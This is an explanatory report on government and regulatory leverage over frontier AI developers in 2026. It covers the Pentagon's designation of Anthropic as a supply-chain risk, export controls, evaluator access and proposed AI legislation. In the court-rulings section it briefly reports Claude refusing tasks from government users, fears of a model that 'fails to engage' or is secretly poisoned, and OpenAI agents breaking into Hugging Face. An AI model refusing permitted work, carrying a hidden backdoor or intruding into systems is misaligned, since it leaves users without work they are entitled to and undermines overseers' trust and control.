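The best open-weight models are weaker than the closed ones, at least at hacking. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The institutes had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards,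 so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores imply.

A ministry that could manage with the weaker model would depend much less on any foreign developer, but it would still need chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to American AI technology and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models, which might leave a country that relied on Chinese open weights with an increasingly outdated model.

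Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger to national security lies mostly in the future, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic mistakes that a defender can fix without frontier AI. Most government work probably doesn't depend on frontier AI yet either. A ministry that lost its best model tomorrow could generally return to the methods it used two years ago, but this will become much harder once it has let go of the staff who know those methods.

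## The United States government against Anthropic in 2026

The American government needed Anthropic's Claude much less than it needed SpaceX's rockets, and in 2026 it acted against Anthropic twice. In February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude after the company refused to let the military use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic fought the order in two courts, which reached different results. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company complied by switching them off worldwide.

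### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

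The military had its own versions of Claude and could use them for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to. The company could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered, so it had no technical way to enforce these limits.

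In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

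The tension grew after an Anthropic executive, by Michael's account, questioned Claude's use in a real operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to prevent it.

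Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

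### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth's announcement could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing government customers would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, his post required each of them to choose between the military and Anthropic, which could hardly run Claude without their data centres.

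The formal decision that followed was narrower. In early March, Hegseth issued designations under two different laws naming Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence systems and contracts on security grounds. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed them, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What it took to remove Claude

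Civilian agencies acted on the order within hours or days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the Friday of Trump's post, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had no Anthropic models left. The health department told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". In the SpaceX contract review, officials had checked what they would lose before anyone acted, whereas here the order came before the checking. These agencies could evidently manage without Claude for a while, although their officials may also have feared the president more than a gap in service.

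On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. In the meantime, the department required Anthropic, which it had just called a national security risk, to keep supplying it. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked for an emergency halt to the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A phase-out limits disruption, but if the department had really expected sabotage, it presumably would not have allowed six months.

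Court rulings then suspended part of the removal. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. Anthropic was therefore excluded from Pentagon work but could still sell to other agencies.

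The Pentagon was apparently still removing Claude on 25 September, more than three weeks after its own deadline, judging by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The lawsuits may explain some of the delay. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

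The government also made an exception for a Claude model it particularly wanted. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it for defensive work. Within weeks, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was removing the company's older ones.

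OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's post. In a memo to staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". One of Anthropic's commercial partners also switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Signing a new supplier is quicker than rebuilding every system around its models, so OpenAI's announcement is probably stronger evidence that the Pentagon was confident it could do without Claude than of how soon it could.

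### What it cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could easily afford to lose it.

Other customers mattered much more. Over a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and contractors began looking for ways to stop using Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These were the company's own estimates, made in a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against them.

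Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that the forecast was wrong or that the courts prevented most of the damage. The number of its larger business customers rose more than twelvefold in the year to September, and investors were eager to buy its shares in November. The government argued in California that the company was obviously doing well. Judge Lin replied that it was doing well because she had suspended the measures after less than a month. Anthropic's growth therefore shows that it could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. Nobody knows whether it could have survived Hegseth's original ban, which might have forced its cloud suppliers to stop doing business with it too.

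### Two laws and two rulings

The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains much of the difference between the rulings:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
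| Who ruled | Judge Lin, 27 August | The D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | It remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the government's own words. In the four-page memo that was the only justification for the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. The department had used Claude under the same two limits from the start and had raised no security concern about them.

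The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, government lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their argument rested only on their distrust of Anthropic.

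Lin found that the government had also denied Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

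The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under Section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" broadly. They reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's reasons do not matter under this law. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because Section 3252 requires an adversary and Section 4713 does not.

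They found "ample support" for the department's fears. Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and the argument about the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as expected. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic might train a later model to enforce its contractual limits, so a defence system built on Claude could "fail to engage" when the military needed it, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

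The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. They held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation (opinion summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk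 Label*.

Differences between the two laws can explain why one designation failed and the other survived, but not why the courts saw the government's motives so differently. The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin discussed one episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) similarly questions the appeals court's reliance on refusals that Anthropic later resolved.

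The majority's worry about future models is more reasonable than the government's initial claim about a remote off switch, because testing may not reveal everything a new model will refuse to do. But the department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before approving it, and a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses could also deliver a model that behaved unexpectedly. Anthropic differed mainly in saying openly which uses it opposed. Those stated objections give a buyer real reason for concern, but also more warning than it would get from a supplier that kept its objections private.

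Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

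Until then, contractors have to treat the surviving designation as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic had to defeat both designations to return to Pentagon work.

### Refusing a supplier's terms, or punishing a critic?

On one reading, the government refused to let a private company decide how the military could fight. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, wrote the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they cannot remove Amodei.

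This argument can justify more than ending Anthropic's own contract. If a contractor built Claude into a targeting system, the military would face the same limits through the contractor's product. Barring contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work is therefore consistent with wanting to avoid depending on Anthropic's terms.

On the other reading, the government punished a company for disagreeing in public. The dispute could have ended quietly, since Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Instead, the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth tried to forbid commerce unrelated to the military. Trump's order also covered the federal housing regulator, which had no apparent connection to the dispute over autonomous weapons.

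The government probably had both motives. The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to stop buying Claude, and this was clear before the dispute became public. In April all three appeals judges, including Henderson, wrote that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But the reason to stop buying Claude does not explain the attempt to drive away Anthropic's other business partners.

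If the government drops a supplier whose terms it dislikes, other developers learn that limits on military use can lose them a contract, but if it tries to ruin the supplier, they learn to keep quiet. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. A government that deters such objections may avoid depending on a supplier's judgement but also lose a useful source of warnings.

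### The June export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report, with some scepticism, that the official reason was cybersecurity. An earlier preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

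Businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. If a European bank had begun using one of the new models to find flaws in its own software, it would have had to stop partway through, even though it had done nothing wrong and its own government had no say in the decision. It could presumably return to an older model, but fixing the flaws it had already found might take longer.

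Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model in the same period. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules or statutes. A private settlement can restore service quickly, but foreign customers cannot easily learn from it what would cause another suspension.

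The Commerce Department clearly had the authority to stop the models, since Anthropic withdrew them without waiting for a court. It is less clear that it had the authority to keep them offline. A few weeks may have been enough if officials wanted time to check the company's precautions, but they gave way if their aim was to keep foreigners from using the models. The losses may have influenced them, because the order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off American customers, whose complaints American officials have more reason to heed.

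### Why the government could act

The Pentagon could drop Claude mainly because it could use other vendors. Hegseth's remark about those vendors was the opposite of what officials found when they reviewed SpaceX's contracts in 2025. Claude also needed no special factory or launch pad, and it ran on other companies' clouds.

But the Pentagon did not get what it had demanded, Claude without the two limits. In Emerson's terms, neither side had much power over the other, because Anthropic had plenty of other customers and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which was ready to take over. The relationship broke down without either side giving in over Anthropic's terms.

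If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity. A shared refusal would be a version of Emerson's coalition, this time among suppliers. It could prevent dangerous uses but would also leave an elected government with less choice.

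The courts did not require the government to keep buying from Anthropic. Even Lin's ruling let the Pentagon stop doing business with the company, but it blocked the attempt to make other customers and suppliers do the same. Her preliminary order came 27 days after Trump's post. If Anthropic had waited six months for the final ruling, its cloud providers might have had to decide whether to obey Hegseth long before a judge found that he had no power to command them.

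These episodes are good evidence that a government can act against a frontier developer whose products it uses. But both orders were relatively easy to give. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products and had a competitor ready to replace them. The models that Anthropic withdrew in June were so new that few customers could have reorganised their work around them, and older versions could do much of the same work. Neither order required Anthropic to stop training models or to cut off the thousands of businesses that already relied on Claude.

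## Legislators and regulators

Officials could sign the 2026 orders against Anthropic in an afternoon, but a law takes longer because a legislature has to pass it, somebody has to enforce it, and courts may spend years reviewing a penalty. A company that opposes a law can rally its users, threaten to move, limit what regulators learn, or appeal until the penalty hardly matters. But in 2026, the largest AI developers asked Congress to pass laws that would bind them.

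### TikTok's users and an unenforced law

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, about nine months to sell the app's American business. If it did not sell, app stores and hosting companies that continued to serve the app would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion.

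TikTok had already tried to mobilize its users against the bill. In March 2024 it urged them to phone their representatives, and callers overwhelmed congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill the same day, 50 to 0. Some members took the calls as proof of how easily the app could influence Americans.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline for about half a day that weekend, then returned after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay the ban. On his first day as president he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the order over the next year. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that left it just under 20 per cent of a new American company. The law therefore changed TikTok's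 ownership, but a year late and on terms the president had accepted.

Users were probably only part of the reason for the delay. Trump believed TikTok had helped him with young voters, but he was also negotiating with China over trade, and a major Republican donor had a large stake in ByteDance. Still, the timing fits Culpepper and Thelen's account of politicians who fear users' anger. Members of Congress voted for a ban that would start months later, whereas Trump would have had to take the app away from people on his first day. A law that lets a regulator halt ChatGPT could similarly pass by a wide margin and then be very hard to use.

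### Delaware and the threat to leave

Delaware is the legal home of about two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and fees and taxes from incorporation supply more than a quarter of the state's general revenue. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's and Tesla's incorporation to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware. Dropbox chose Nevada, and in early 2025 news reports said Meta was considering a move.

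Delaware changed its company law in March 2025, about five weeks after senators introduced the bill. Under earlier rulings, judges usually scrutinized a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder unless both independent directors and the other shareholders had approved it. For most deals, either approval is now enough to avoid that scrutiny. The law also narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue.

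Supporters said that the courts had become unpredictable and that the bill restored a sensible balance. They may have believed this, but the speed of the change suggests that the fear of losing companies mattered a great deal. A company can change its state of incorporation with a board decision and a shareholder vote, without moving any offices or employees. This made the threat to leave easy to carry out, and Delaware had few other ways to replace the revenue it would lose.

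Most regulators are in a stronger position than Delaware was. An AI developer can't escape California's safety law by reincorporating in Nevada, for example. But a threat to move headquarters can affect officials who want jobs and tax revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having any such plan. The attorney general let the restructuring go ahead the following month, with conditions and a promise from OpenAI to stay, so the case is weak evidence that the reported threat worked.

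### Evaluators who need permission

A regulator cannot order a company to fix a danger the regulator does not know about. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers for early access, and neither has had a general legal right to demand a model before its release.

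Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It reportedly gave Britain's AI Security Institute access only after the release. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said that it was honouring its commitments. Whether or not Google broke the commitment, the institute had no power to delay the release.

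Outside evaluators' access has since improved at one company, Anthropic. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have had employee-like access there since mid-October 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They could notice a problem during training, whereas outside testers usually see only a finished model. Amodei had promised evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

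But Anthropic issued the badges and can presumably cancel them. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even without a threat from the company. Withdrawing access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a less prominent evaluator, or one working with a company that had made no public promises, would have less.

### Fines that take years to collect

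Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission usually leads the EU's privacy cases against them. Its ten largest fines between 2021 and 2025 total about €4.0 billion, including €1.2 billion against Meta and €530 million against TikTok. By early 2026 it had reportedly collected around €20 million, or 0.5 per cent.

The commission can't collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and the court waits if the company appeals. WhatsApp was still contesting a €225 million fine from September 2021 more than four years later. Companies have a right to appeal, and judges sometimes find that a regulator made a mistake, but delay also benefits a company that expects to lose. If it can earn 5 per cent a year on the money and owes no interest, delaying a €1.2 billion fine for five years saves it about €260 million in today's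 terms.

A fine can change what a company does even while it is unpaid, because the company has to set money aside and because regulators often attach orders to fines. But AI developers release several generations of models in five years, so a court might confirm a penalty for an unsafe release long after the company has retired the model and its customers have moved to a more capable one.

### What the industry spent on elections

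AI companies and their backers also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political fund, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who favour light national rules and oppose separate state laws. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

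These early figures are far from a full account of the 2026 elections, but they show that the industry was divided and that Anthropic's side started with much less money. Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill that December. The final version also dropped a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

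Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores only in November, and companies had been lobbying the governor for months, so the election money was probably not the main reason for the weaker law. The money might have more effect on legislators whom nobody has attacked yet. A legislator who sees a fund spend millions against a colleague may make the unrecorded decision not to write an AI bill.

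The money did not prevent Democrats from winning both chambers of Congress in November, and one academic told Newsweek that voters had sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, but a survey earlier in the year had found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

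### Which powers exist, and which have officials used?

Regulators gained significant new powers over AI in 2026, though most are untested:

| Authority | Main powers over frontier developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand documents and access to models, restrict or recall a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Enforceable since 2 August, with no publicly known fine or recall |
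| California | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January, with no publicly known fine |
| New York | Require similar disclosures, seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Require independent audits | Not yet in effect |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigate, and seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices | Investigating several developers |

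The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can require a developer to provide access to a model, which partly solves the evaluators' problem of having to wait for an invitation. A company with $67 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. An order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost the company much more. It would also take the model away from European businesses, so the Commission would face the same choice as the authority with 27 dependent agencies. Trump has also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

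So far, California's law has given officials little beyond information. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but the state cannot use the law to halt a model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this. A developer with annual revenue of $67 billion takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about eight minutes, so public embarrassment probably worries it more than the fine.

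California could make the law more demanding without a new power to stop developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the state will soon start to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to influence regulation in the rest of the United States and abroad.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency relies mostly on a general law against unfair or deceptive practices, and usually cannot impose a fine for a first violation. It has still made companies delete AI models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. Few people outside Everalbum depended on those models. Deleting a model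 that thousands of businesses depend on would be much harder, even if the law were equally clear.

### Why developers started asking for binding rules

AI executives have changed their minds about regulation before. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By autumn 2026 he was again asking for binding rules.

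Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had already called for mandatory testing in June, writing that transparency laws, export controls and data collection were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

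In September, weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A few days later, Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies and democratic governments to control the speed of AI development together. Altman agreed, but said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

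Trump asked on 14 September whether any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Amodei welcomed it, but warned in a later proposal that the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its promises.

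On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI both published essays. Amodei's second *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes five principles for a law, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises in an otherwise hostile article:

1. Developers would have to assess risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
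3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors work inside large banks.
4. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a significantly more capable model to help build the next ones.
5. An agency, such as CAISI, would set levels of capability that no model could pass without adequate safeguards.

The fifth principle goes furthest, because it would let the government stop a model whose safeguards lagged behind its abilities, even if nobody could point to an imminent disaster. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with little or no human help. It would give staff time to study a model before it helped build the next one.

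OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes "a starting point" for safety standards that companies would share. It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei's proposal is more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI and contains more explicit limits.

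The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, gives Congress a possible starting point. Its duties grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei's fifth principle sets a lower bar and would let officials act while a danger was still uncertain, when customers would have had less time to build a new model into their work.

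Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. The requirement could make a shutdown technically possible without making anyone more willing to order one.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any law Trump vetoes will need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. That is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, including many Republicans. The developers may therefore be asking for rules they do not expect to face soon, which would make the request less risky for them. However, Amodei also asked for mandatory testing in June, when he could not have known who would win.

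### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. A Townhall column cites America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when he called its strategy "sophisticated" and "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared a proposed national AI regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that slow approvals would let China win (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

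Sacks's best-known reply came on 13 September, a day after Amodei's first essay, when he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed neither a law nor an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he said, people would know that they wanted to keep out competitors.

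Other critics made the same charge after the November essays. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that large companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out everyone else (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also objected that Amodei gives little thought to controlling the officials who would have the power to block models. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) similarly asks who would benefit most from the proposed rules.

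Sacks is right that a company can slow down on its own, and both Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2026. But a company may be willing to wait three months only if its rivals also have to. His claim of a duopoly looks doubtful. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November and says one of them leads a ranking of coding agents. Hot Air's article reports that a Chinese open-weight model was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model on one index. If rivals are that close, a pause by two companies would not slow frontier development for long.

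The critics also disagree about what regulation would do to the companies. Trump suggested it would bankrupt them, while Sacks thinks it would protect them. Both could be right about different laws, so it makes sense to examine a bill's details before judging its supporters' motives.

### What evidence would separate capture from restraint?

Anthropic's desire to stay ahead proves little about its motives. Amodei argues that safe practices spread faster when the leading company adopts them, because companies competing with it for staff and customers have to follow. Someone who believed this would want Anthropic to keep its lead, and so would someone who cared only about money. They would be more likely to disagree about rules that made Anthropic safer but reduced its lead.

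The size of the companies covered by a law is one useful piece of evidence. According to a critic quoted by Hot Air, draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with at least 10^25 calculations. California and New York use 10^26, and today's leading models take around 10^27. A low threshold matters because an audit costs a small company almost as much as a large one. As a rough illustration, suppose a chip that rents for $2 an hour does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, and an audit costs $5 million:

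| Calculations used in training | Approximate cost of training | Audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 36% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |

An audit that a frontier developer could easily afford could stop a start-up from training a model at the lowest threshold. Amodei says that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. If so, Anthropic should be able to accept a threshold of 10^26 or higher, or an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as in an earlier House draft. A lower threshold can also be defended on safety grounds, because models are becoming more capable for the same amount of computing and a fixed threshold could miss dangerous ones.

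The same draft raises more serious doubts because it seems to differ from Amodei's public position. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics also think it sets the standard for blocking a model so high that no official would ever meet it. In his November essay, however, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and officials to be able to block models before a disaster is imminent. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Whether the new version matches the November essay will be better evidence of what the company wants than either essay.

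Anthropic's position on liability counts in its favour. Sacks accused the developers of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, and Townhall's column complained that the September essay did not mention liability. Under the November proposal, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every safety rule. A company looking mainly for protection would probably have asked for the opposite. This liability provision also needs to appear in the bill itself.

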